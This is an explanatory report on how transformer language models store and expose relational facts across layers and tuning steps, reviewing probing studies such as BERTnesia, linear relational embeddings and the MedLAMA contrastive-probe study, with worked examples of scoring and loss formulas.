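# Layer depth, tuning depth and relational knowledge in transformer language models

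## Relations, layers and tuning: the terms of the question

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text or a word that someone has blanked out. Predicting well requires knowledge of facts as well as grammar. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has picked up a fact from its training text, and researchers have spent several years studying how models store such facts. Part of that work sorts facts by relation type, the kind of link that a fact expresses. "Capital of" links a city to a country, and "may treat" links a drug to a disease. Models process text in a stack of layers, and developers can continue training them after the initial training. Researchers can therefore ask which layer is best for recovering each relation type, and how much extra training brings it out best.

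### What a layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Before a transformer processes a sentence, software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, uses the word "bank" as an example. The word starts with the same vector in "river bank" as in a sentence about depositing money, but the transformer's layers change the two vectors until they are very different.

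Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For every token, it computes a score against other tokens and mixes in information from the high-scoring ones, so that "river" can change the vector at "bank". The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result to the original length. The numbers that govern both parts are the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. By Barolo's count, about two-thirds of them are in the feed-forward parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, associates the feed-forward parts with retrieving facts and attention with carrying information between tokens.

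Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so a running representation, which researchers call the residual stream, accumulates on its way up the stack. Let h₄ be a token's vector after layer 4, a₅ the output of attention in layer 5, and m₅ the output of the MLP in layer 5. Then

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅

and, since h₄ is itself a sum of the same kind,

h₅ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₅ + m₅)

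where h₀ is the starting vector. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply in each layer.) The vector after layer 5 therefore still contains whatever layer 2 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by adding the opposite.

Layer depth is how far up a model's stack of layers a researcher takes a representation or makes a change. The base version of BERT, Google's 2018 model, has 12 layers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers gives its relative depth, which puts models with different numbers of layers on one scale. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 63 of 126 both have a relative depth of 0.5, but whether they function similarly has to be tested.

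### Filling a blank and predicting the next token

Transformers also differ in which tokens can influence which. In an encoder such as BERT, every token's vector can draw on the tokens to its left and right. Developers train an encoder by blanking out words and having the model fill them in. In a decoder, such as the GPT models and today's chat systems, a token's vector can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and developers train the model to predict the next token. After the last layer, a final component turns one vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. An encoder uses the vector at the blank, and a decoder uses the vector at the last token so far.

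This affects where a fact can show up inside the model. In the unfinished sentence "France has as its capital the city of", a decoder computes the vector at "France" without any influence from the later word "capital", so it can only combine the country with the relation at "capital" or a later word. An encoder has no such restriction. A finding about layers in BERT, which is an encoder, therefore needs to be tested again before anyone applies it to a decoder.

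### Triples, cloze queries and scores

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types and a set of triples, each of which names a subject, a relation and an object. To query a language model about a triple, a researcher writes a sentence template for the relation, inserts the subject and leaves the object blank, producing a cloze query. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used cloze queries to test models on facts from several sources, including Wikidata, the public knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia. *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to biomedicine. The method also works for lexical relations, which hold between words, such as the past tenses, plurals and opposites that *Relation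 Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested alongside capitals and languages.

| Kind of relation | Triple | Cloze query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | France, capital, Paris | The capital of France is ____ | Paris |
| Biomedical | entecavir, may prevent, hepatitis B | Entecavir may prevent ____ | hepatitis B |
| Lexical | walk, past tense, walked | The past tense of "walk" is ____ | walked |

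Researchers rank candidate answers by the probability the model assigns them, then score the ranking. The measure acc@k is the share of queries whose correct answer is among the top k candidates. P@1 is the share whose top candidate is correct, so it equals acc@1. Suppose a model is given ten "capital of" queries and ranks the right city first in three, second to tenth in four, and lower in the other three. P@1 is then 30%, and acc@10 is (3 + 4)/10, or 70%.

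Gaps of that size occur in practice. BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts that Petroni and colleagues tested in 2019, and in the top ten for around 60%. For Llama 3 8B, a decoder, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5 on facts from DBpedia, another public knowledge base. So one layer may do better than another on a relation at one value of k but not at another.

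A model's score also depends on the pool of candidate answers. Petroni and colleagues used only single-token answers and ranked them within a vocabulary of about 21,000. Only 2.6% of the answers in Meng and colleagues' biomedical collection are single tokens, so for their own method they ranked whole entity names instead. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable.

Relation types also differ in difficulty, apart from any effect of layers. BERT-large reached a P@1 of 74.5% on one-to-one relations like "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. Always giving the most common object for the relation would have scored about 22% on the many-to-many relations, so BERT-large's score there is little evidence that it had learned more than which answers are frequent.

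### Fine-tuning, and two meanings of its depth

During training, the model predicts a token, a program compares the prediction with the actual token in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable next time. Each adjustment is called a step. Fine-tuning repeats this process on an already trained model, with a smaller, more specific set of examples and sometimes a target other than the next token. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. If each step uses a batch of 100 sentences, an epoch over 10,000 sentences takes 100 steps.

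LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory because it freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Each addition is the product of two narrow matrices, which together have far fewer entries than the weight matrix they modify.

Writers can mean different things by the depth of tuning. Meng and colleagues use "tuning depths" for numbers of training steps. *IRIS* (2026), a study of transformers that process images, uses "unfreeze depth" for the layer from which fine-tuning may change the network, with everything below it frozen. To avoid confusion, this report uses "tuning depth" for the length of tuning, in steps or epochs, and "tuning site" for the set of layers that may change during tuning.

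A researcher can vary the tuning site or the tuning depth while holding the other fixed. *Aletheia* (2026) compares LoRA in every layer with LoRA in only half of the layers, chosen for their sensitivity to the training data, and runs both for 200 steps in its matched comparisons. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes runs on BERT-type models with the lower half of the layers frozen, which last three epochs, like the standard runs. Finding the best tuning depth for a relation requires the opposite design, in which the site stays fixed and the number of steps varies.

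The amount of training material is separate from tuning depth but easy to mistake for it. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) placed LoRA in early, middle, late or all layers and used "training budget" to mean the number of examples for each item the model has to learn. More examples over the same number of epochs also means more training steps, so budget and tuning depth can rise together unless the experimenter separates them.

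### Recoverable, stored, used

A probe tests whether a piece of information can be recovered from a model's internal representations. It is usually a small classifier. A researcher collects vectors from one layer, labels each with the right answer and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector. If it succeeds on new vectors, the information is recoverable at that layer. A very flexible probe may succeed by learning the task on its own, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and measure how far its score on the real labels exceeds its score on the random ones.

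Saying that information is stored in a layer is a different claim, namely that the layer's weights hold it. The sum in the formula for h₅ shows how the two claims can differ. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 adds the information that France's capital is Paris, and no later layer removes it. A probe will find it at layer 9, although layer 9's weights did not supply it. Conversely, a layer's weights may hold a fact that appears in no vector until a prompt elicits it.

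A model uses information at a layer if it relies on that information there when it answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between information a probe can recover and information the model uses one of their principles for research on models' internals, because a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count with high accuracy from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another run left the answer unchanged, so the model was not using the count there. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count.

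The test for whether a model uses information is therefore to intervene, by removing or changing the information, and see whether the output changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that an unchanged output does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold the same information in a second place or reach the answer by another route.

Something similar happens with facts in language models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three models and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a linear probe to judge from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add the true answer to the candidates in those cases, so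 the probe shows that the model's state can help recognise the answer, which may be easier than producing it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studied storage in whole models using only their behaviour. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since storage required success on only one of two tasks, while recall required success on all four questions. Still, a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, and this kind of test does not show which layer holds a fact.

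### The claim about relation types

The central claim, which Meng and colleagues drew from their work on biomedical BERT models, is that relation types differ in both their best layer and their best number of tuning steps. To take invented numbers, "may treat" might be most recoverable from layer 9 after 100 steps, and "may prevent" from layer 12 after 200. Any single choice of layer and stopping point would then put some relations at a disadvantage. This claim led to a proposal that developers should carry out knowledge infusion layer by layer and relation by relation. Knowledge infusion is further training that puts many facts into a model, often from a knowledge base. The claim is about layer depth and tuning depth, but the proposal also involves the tuning site.

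## Reading facts from each layer of an unchanged model

One way to test whether relation types have different best layers is to keep the model's weights fixed and probe the vector at the blank after each layer, using the same cloze queries each time. Wallat, Singh and Anand did this with BERT in *BERTnesia* (2020; extended version 2021). BERT is now an old model, but few studies have looked so directly at layers and relation types together.

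### BERT's twelve layers

BERT's own output component works only with the last layer's vectors. Wallat and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of it for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, keeping BERT itself frozen. Each copy, called a readout, learned to fill in blanks in a Wikipedia sample of about two million tokens, using only its own layer's vectors.

The researchers then tested all 12 readouts on the LAMA queries, which Petroni and colleagues compiled in 2019. The largest part, T-REx, has 34,017 queries on 41 relation types from Wikidata. The other queries are less useful for comparing relation types. They consist of 5,528 about where and when people were born or where they died, 12,514 about common sense ("Rocks are ____") and 305 adapted from a reading test.

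On average, P@1 on T-REx rises with every layer, slowly up to layer 8 and steeply after it, and reaches 29% at layer 12. Most relation types follow this curve. For six of them (about 15%), the score doubles at the last layer, though the absolute gain can be small. "Official language of" can be recovered only from the last two layers, "member of" becomes harder to recover in the last layers, and "diplomatic relation" cannot be recovered from any layer. An intermediate layer gives the best score for 7% of relation types. Individual facts can also become harder to recover in later layers. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ____", Philadelphia ranks first at layer 10 but 26th at the last layer.

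Wallat and colleagues repeated the measurement on five versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned. They trained two to mark the answer to a question in a given passage, using the reading tests SQuAD 1 and SQuAD 2 (the second adds questions the passage does not answer). They trained a third to rank passages by relevance to a search query, using Microsoft's MS MARCO. The last two continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training on text from SQuAD or MS MARCO.

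| Version of BERT | P@1 on T-REx, last layer | P@1 on T-REx, all layers pooled | Relation types best at an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29% | 34% | 7% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1 | 6% | 15% | 43% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2 | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| Blank-filling, SQuAD text | 15% | 23% | 12% |
| Blank-filling, MS MARCO text | 14% | 21% | 10% |
| Passage ranking, MS MARCO | 23% | 29% | 2% |

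The layer curves of the original and fine-tuned models nearly coincide up to layer 6 and then separate. The model fine-tuned for ranking stays close to the original, and only one relation type does best below its last layer. In the model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1, about 18 do. Both models started from the same weights and were tested on the same relation types, so the best layer for a relation depends partly on how fine-tuning changed the upper layers.

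Some of the drop may come from the test itself, which asks models to fill in blanks after they have trained on another task. Wallat and colleagues checked this by measuring each version's prediction error on ordinary blanks. The error rises from 2.12 to 2.93 after SQuAD 1 training, so this training did make the model worse at filling blanks. But the two versions that continued training on blank-filling have a lower error than the original (1.76 and 1.93), and they still answer only about half as many T-REx queries from the last layer. The averages also don't show how many individual facts were lost and gained. After blank-filling on SQuAD text, BERT could no longer answer 21% of the T-REx facts it had known, but it could answer new ones equal to 19% of that original number.

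### Three relation types out of 41

For the original BERT, 7% is three of the 41 relation types. The 2021 version of the study counts a relation type only if an intermediate layer beats the last one at p < 0.05, meaning that a gap that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the two layers were equally good. If there were no real differences, about two of the 41 tests (41 × 0.05) would still pass by chance, and three or more would pass about a third of the time.

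That estimate could be too low or too high. The last layer is compared with 11 others, which makes a false positive more likely than in a single comparison. If all 12 layers were equally good and the comparisons were independent, another layer would appear to beat the last one by chance in 43% of relation types. Neither condition holds in BERT, where neighbouring layers have similar vectors and most relation types improve towards the top, so false positives should be much less common. The paper does not name the test or any correction for the number of comparisons, so it is unclear whether the three cases are real.

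The 2020 version reports the same 7% without a significance test. It counts a relation type if its average is lower at the last layer than at some earlier layer. By that criterion, the last layer was at least as good as any other for 38 of the 41 relation types. The exceptions also depend on the measure. Under P@10, the share that does best at an intermediate layer falls to 2%, or one relation type. The original BERT therefore gives little support to the idea that relation types have different best layers, because nearly all of them do best at the last layer.

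The set-up also favours layer 12. As Wallat and colleagues point out, BERT's last layers specialise in filling blanks, which is what the test requires. Each readout also starts from weights suited to layer 12. In the 2020 version, readouts that started from random weights did worse on the last few layers, but the 2021 version reports no significant difference.

The 43% after SQuAD 1 training is harder to attribute to chance, because the last layer's average score fell from 29% to 6%. But the figure reflects damage to the upper layers, which affected some relation types more than others.

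The study's main finding, that intermediate layers contribute 17–60% of the knowledge in the model, also needs careful reading. It is based on comparing the last layer's score with a pooled score for all layers, which are 29% and 34% for the original BERT on T-REx. The paper's formula defines the pooled score as the highest P@1 of any layer, but average P@1 peaks at layer 12, the last layer, so applying the formula to the averages gives 29%. Picking the best layer for each relation type would not give 34% either, since the three exceptions would have to gain about 68 points each to raise the average by five. The figures make sense if a query counts as correct when any of the 12 layers' readouts is correct.

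Counting this way gives the model 12 attempts at each query, and adding attempts can raise the score but never lower it. If each readout had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one would be right 46% of the time. Real readouts agree with each other far more than independent ones would, so the true inflation is smaller, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much smaller. A fair baseline would train 12 readouts on the last layer alone, each from a different random start, and pool those. Someone who queries BERT for an unknown fact also has no way of knowing which layer's answer to trust when the 12 layers conflict.

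### What a probe may learn by itself

Each readout has about 24 million weights, more than a fifth of the total for BERT and the readout combined. It also trains on Wikipedia, the source of the T-REx facts. It could therefore learn some answers on its own, or at least learn that "English" is a good guess after "the official language of".

This objection applies to probes in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put it as a choice of metaphor. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, which only take a reading. Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material. To separate the two, they had probes learn a control task, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps throughout. The labels have no pattern, so a probe can only do well by memorising them.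 The measure of interest is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simple one scores 96% and 71%. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the simple probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of a vector's entries, were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

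Control tasks are also flawed, because they assume that the model's vectors hold nothing that helps with the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper had suggested that this method learned the least by itself. It probably scored so high because each word has a fixed label and a word's vector identifies the word, which is enough to look the label up.

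A control also has to target the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on AUROC, a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The equivalent for facts would be to shuffle the objects within each relation type. A probe that relied only on which answers are common for "official language of" would then do as well on the shuffled facts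 as on the real ones.

Wallat and colleagues ran neither kind of control, but their results partly answer the objection. All 12 readouts are the same size and were trained on the same text, yet those on the lower layers score poorly. If the answers were stored in the readouts themselves, every readout would score well. The objection therefore casts more doubt on how high the scores are than on their rise across layers. It still matters for comparing relation types, because a readout can learn a good default guess for some types and not for others.

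### Linear maps from subject to object

A natural reply to the objection is to use a probe too simple to learn facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) went further and used a probe that needs no training. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 28-layer decoder.

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some layer, and let o be the final vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s through a complicated function F, so o = F(s). The question is whether a much simpler function could replace F for a single relation.

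For a subject whose vector is s₀, one can compute how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix J, called the Jacobian. Near s₀, the function is then approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which is a matrix times s plus a constant vector. Hernandez and colleagues computed both parts for eight example subjects of a relation and averaged them, which gave one matrix W and one constant b for the whole relation:

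LRE(s) = βWs + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The factor β corrects the averaged matrix, which underestimates how much the output changes between one subject and another. For four measured relations, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times larger. The paper sets β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

The researchers tested the map on subjects outside the eight examples. They measured its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which its top token matched the model's own. Their 47 relations covered facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, and faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of them. It was 88% for capital cities and 95% for past tenses, but 7% for a person's father and 6% for a company's CEO, although GPT-J itself named dozens of CEOs correctly. Faithfulness for the CEO relation stayed low whichever layer they used.

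The maps can also recover a fact that the model fails to state. In each of 11,891 prompts, the researchers asserted a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of cases. The map, applied to the vector at "England", ranked the true answer first in 54%.

To choose a layer for each relation, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. They calculated what change to the subject's vector should switch the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", made the change, and checked whether the answer switched. It switched 81% of the time on average. They kept the layer where this method worked best for each relation, and their appendix lists the choices for 46 relations. These range from the starting vector, before layer 1, to layer 11, and 32 of them fall in layers 4 to 8.

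BERTnesia, by contrast, found that the top layer was nearly always best, but the two studies read vectors at different positions in the text. Wallat and colleagues took the vector at the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer. Hernandez and colleagues took the vector at the subject, where GPT-J has collected information about Miles Davis but is not yet predicting an instrument. Which layer is best therefore has to be stated for a particular position.

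The words after the subject also affect how well the map works. For "plays the sport of", the map works well from layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness collapses. When the researchers removed the relation words, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late layers drop information about the subject to prepare the next word, but keep it when the next word is the object itself.

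The layer chosen for each relation is also somewhat doubtful. Layer 3 was chosen for "capital city" and layer 10 for "largest city", though both relations link countries to cities and often have the same answer. It seems unlikely that GPT-J handles them seven layers apart. Each test covered only about 16 countries, and changing the model's answer worked 99% of the time for both relations. With scores so close to 100%, several layers probably did about equally well, and the result for a single country could determine which one was chosen.

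### Why some relations are easier to read

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict how well a linear probe will perform. Their probe identifies which of 16 relation types links two entities in a sentence, rather than identifying the object. Its input comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer, just before the model writes the second entity. The probe was trained on only five examples per relation type.

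The probe was tested on three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the results varied widely by relation type. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 99% of the time when it answered "constellation" (the link between a star and its constellation), but 40% of the time when it answered "part of".

Three properties of the relations were associated with this precision. The first is the number of possible answers. Wikidata has 88 different objects for "constellation" and 576,931 for "part of". The second is the number of Wikidata links between the two entities, which averages 1.0 for "constellation" but about 2 for "mother", "child" and "spouse", presumably because Wikidata records family ties in both directions. The probe did badly on all three family relations. The third is lexical similarity, or how alike the wording is across a relation's example sentences. Precision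 was higher for relations with more similar sentences.

Popovič and Färber say that they cannot separate the possible explanations. In their data, the eight relation types with the widest range of answers all have a lexical similarity of zero, and the other eight are all above zero, so an effect of one property could be mistaken for an effect of the other. They also checked whether the probe was just spotting telltale words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses", and found that only 5–8% of its errors clearly fitted that pattern. This is some evidence against wording as the main cause, though it concerns only the errors.

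Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, attribute the differences in faithfulness between relations to the subject. In the more recent OLMo-3-7B, they found the same spread as Hernandez and colleagues, from 87.5% faithfulness for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They then built a similar map that involves no relation. It uses the neutral prompt "France is known for", with other countries as its examples, and reads every subject at a single fixed layer. For each relation, they measured how highly this map ranked the answer the model gives when asked about that relation directly.

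Across 28 relations, that ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. A relation is therefore easy to read largely when its answer is among the things most strongly associated with the subject. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.76, when the researchers allowed for how many subjects share each answer. The number of possible answers still mattered at the extremes. Gender was easy to read from a first name, even though a name is not "known for" its gender, because there are only two possible answers. Fathers, for which there are hundreds of possible answers, were harder to read than the neutral map predicted.

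Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation from 36 combinations, using the same subjects that they then scored. They acknowledge that this inflates the faithfulness figures. The neutral map is less prone to this bias because its layer was the same for every relation.

A linear map made for one relation may also capture something broader. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied maps made for one relation to others, in a collection of 79 relations that overlap by design. Maps often worked across relations that share a broad property, such as country or gender. The researchers conclude that a map mostly extracts such a property and does not encode the particular relation. If so, the best layer for "capital city" may be a good layer for anything to do with a country.

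### Different curves without different places of storage

Properties like these could produce different layer curves even if the model stored every relation in the same layers. This is because P@1 counts a correct answer only when it ranks above every other candidate, and a relation with more possible answers has more competing candidates.

Suppose the right answer's score grows by 0.3 per layer in every relation, while each wrong answer has a random score from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If a relation has five possible answers, the best of the four wrong ones scores 1.03 on average, and the right answer passes it at layer 4. If there are a thousand possible answers, the best of the 999 wrong ones scores 3.24 on average, and the right answer doesn't pass it until layer 11. A researcher would see one relation emerge early and the other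 late, though the information built up at the same rate in both.

The layers that Hernandez and colleagues chose show a slight trend in this direction. Counting the starting vector as layer 0, the average chosen layer is 5.0 for relations with at most 10 different answers in their data and 7.6 for those with 50 or more. But the second group includes four relations between words, such as past tenses, with layers from 8 to 11. Without them its average is 6.7, so the number of different answers can explain only part of the spread. Ties between layers also add noise to all of these numbers.

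Surface cues would also shift the curves. The chosen layer for guessing gender from a first name is the starting vector, before the model has done any processing, because the name itself indicates the gender. Wallat and colleagues mention earlier work in which BERT predicted that people with French-sounding names were French citizens. For relations like nationality or native language, a probe may rely on the spelling of the name at a low layer and on a remembered fact at a higher one.

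Theory also gives a reason not to assume that a probe's curve across layers shows where facts are stored. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied small one-layer transformers that memorise artificial facts. They proved that a subject's starting vector can hold the sum of its answers for all relations, while a small MLP selects the answer for the relation in the prompt. In experiments, training produced solutions of this form. Because such a model has only one layer, differences in how easily a probe reads its relations cannot come from storage at different depths. Large models need not work this way, but the result shows that a transformer can store different relations without using different depths.

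A stricter comparison would use the same number of competing answers for every relation, for example by ranking the right object against nine wrong ones that are equally common in text, and would average over several phrasings of each query. Neither *BERTnesia* nor the study of linear maps did this for its layer curves. If relations still became recoverable at different depths, the number of competing answers and the wording of the query would not be the reason.

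## Tuning a model briefly before questioning it: the biomedical study

Wallat and colleagues trained a separate readout for each layer of BERT without changing the model's weights. Meng and colleagues, whose biomedical study is the source of the central claim, instead tuned the model itself for less than a minute and then queried it for facts, without training a readout. They posted the study in October 2021 and published it in 2022 at ACL, a conference on language processing. The study tested BERT and its relatives, so its scores are now outdated. The claim about layers and tuning steps depends on how the researchers got those scores.

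### Nineteen kinds of medical fact

The queries come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 150 medical vocabularies. It holds 3.6 million entities and 35.2 million triples of 818 relation types, but much of it makes poor test material. Some relations only organise a vocabulary, and some entities have names like "t(8;21)(q22;q22)", a code for a chromosome rearrangement. After several rounds of manual filtering, Meng and colleagues kept 19 relation types. They drew 1,000 queries at random for each, with at most ten correct answers per query, and named the collection MedLAMA.

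The relation types include "may treat", "may prevent", "occurs after" and several that link diseases to genes, cells or tissues. Some overlap, such as "gene encodes gene product" and "gene product encoded by gene", which express the same link in opposite directions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) reused MedLAMA in *Reliable and diverse evaluation of LLM medical knowledge mastery* and dropped two relation types because they were inverses of others. A pair like this would be a useful check on any result about layers. Both relations cover the same kind of fact, so if their best layers differed, the likely reason would be the direction or wording of the query.

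Only 2.6% of MedLAMA's answers are single tokens, so the methods that existed in 2021 performed poorly on it. A model that fills one blank cannot produce "traumatic arteriovenous fistula", and a researcher who supplies several blanks has to guess how many. X-FACTR fills up to five blanks and can then revise them, but its acc@1 never exceeded 0.74%. Models that write out their answers did no better. Given a query about what a certain disorder after a transplant may involve, SciFive-large, a model trained on biomedical text, generated "similar to our case" and "in this study". These phrases could plausibly continue a sentence in a medical journal, but they don't answer the query. The best earlier method ranks entity names by the average log probability of their tokens. It reached 3.03% acc@10 with BioBERT, a version of BERT with further training on biomedical text.

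Some queries also contain words from their answers. For example, the correct answer to "Dengue virus live antigen CYD serotype 1 may prevent ____" is "Dengue". Meng and colleagues therefore made a second version of the benchmark, the hard set, which leaves out queries that share too many words with their answers. They filtered first by exact word matches and then by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The full set is the original version, with all 19,000 queries.

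### Matching the two halves of a sentence

The researchers' own method, Contrastive-Probe, begins with 10,000 random sentences. For the biomedical models, these come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A program replaces the last half of each sentence with a single blank. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely ____", with "reduces coronavirus infections" as its answer. Tuning then teaches the model to pick out each query's answer from all the texts in the same batch.

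Comparing texts requires one vector for each. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and Meng and colleagues used the last layer's vector at that marker to represent the whole text. Because they removed the model's output component, they could include PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model trained on PubMed text, even though its output component was not public.

Tuning of this kind is contrastive: it pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. The researchers used a common formula for it, called InfoNCE:

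L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xₚ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) / τ) ]

L is the loss, the number that tuning is meant to reduce. The text xᵢ is one member of the batch, xₚ is the other half of its sentence, and f(x) is the vector that the model computes for a text x. The function cos gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum over j covers all the candidate matches in the batch, both queries and answers, including the correct one. The outer sum adds the results for all N texts in the batch. The temperature, τ, sets how much small differences in cosine affect the loss, and the researchers set it to 0.03.

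Take a query whose cosine with its own answer is 0.6, in a batch with only two other candidates, at 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by 0.03 gives 20, 16.67 and 13.33. The fraction inside the logarithm is then

e²⁰ / (e²⁰ + e¹⁶·⁶⁷ + e¹³·³³) = 1 / (1 + 0.0357 + 0.0013) = 0.964

and the loss for this query is −log 0.964, or 0.036. The model already picks the right answer with some confidence, so this query changes the weights very little. If the right answer had the cosine of 0.5 and a wrong one had 0.6, the fraction would be 0.034 and the loss 3.37, over 90 times as large. At a temperature of 1, the original three cosines would give a fraction of 0.367, not much better than a random choice among three. A low temperature therefore makes the model separate right answers from near misses.

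After tuning, the researchers use the model to search a collection of entity names. The model computes a vector for each cloze query, such as "Elvitegravir may prevent ____", and for every name in the collection. A program then ranks the names by how close their vectors are to the query's. An answer's length no longer affects the procedure, because "hepatitis B" and "traumatic arteriovenous fistula" each get a single vector.

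All 19 relation types share the same pool of candidates, which partly answers the objection, raised in the studies of frozen models, that relations with more possible answers are harder to read. But the number of plausible candidates still varies between relations. A template that ends in "is encoded by gene" lets the model rule out every disease and tissue in the pool, while "may have ____" excludes far fewer candidates.

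### Did the tuning supply the facts?

With this method, PubMedBERT averaged 5.71% acc@1 and 24.31% acc@10 on the full set over ten samples of 10,000 sentences. Versions of PubMedBERT infused with medical knowledge had higher averages. The abstract's figure of 28% comes from a separate comparison, in which PubMedBERT scored 27.70%.

Meng and colleagues argue that the facts were in the model before tuning and that tuning only made them accessible. They compare tuning to rewiring a switchboard. Their main evidence is that the choice of sentences hardly matters, since the ten samples gave similar results and so did sentences from Wikipedia.

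The scores also support the view that the models held this knowledge before the tuning. PubMedBERT's acc@10 of 24.31% means it had a correct answer in its top ten for about 4,600 of the 19,000 queries. If the tuning sentences had supplied those facts, nearly half of them would have had to state a fact that happened to be in the test, although the researchers drew the sentences at random. ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and PubMedBERT all trained on PubMed sentences in this step, but their acc@10 was 8.64%, 15.46% and 24.31% respectively, so the difference must come from what the models were like beforehand.

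This is good evidence that the tuning did not teach the facts, but it does not show that every correct answer came from a stored fact. A model could rank the right name highly because the name resembles the query, and tuning could have taught it to favor such names.

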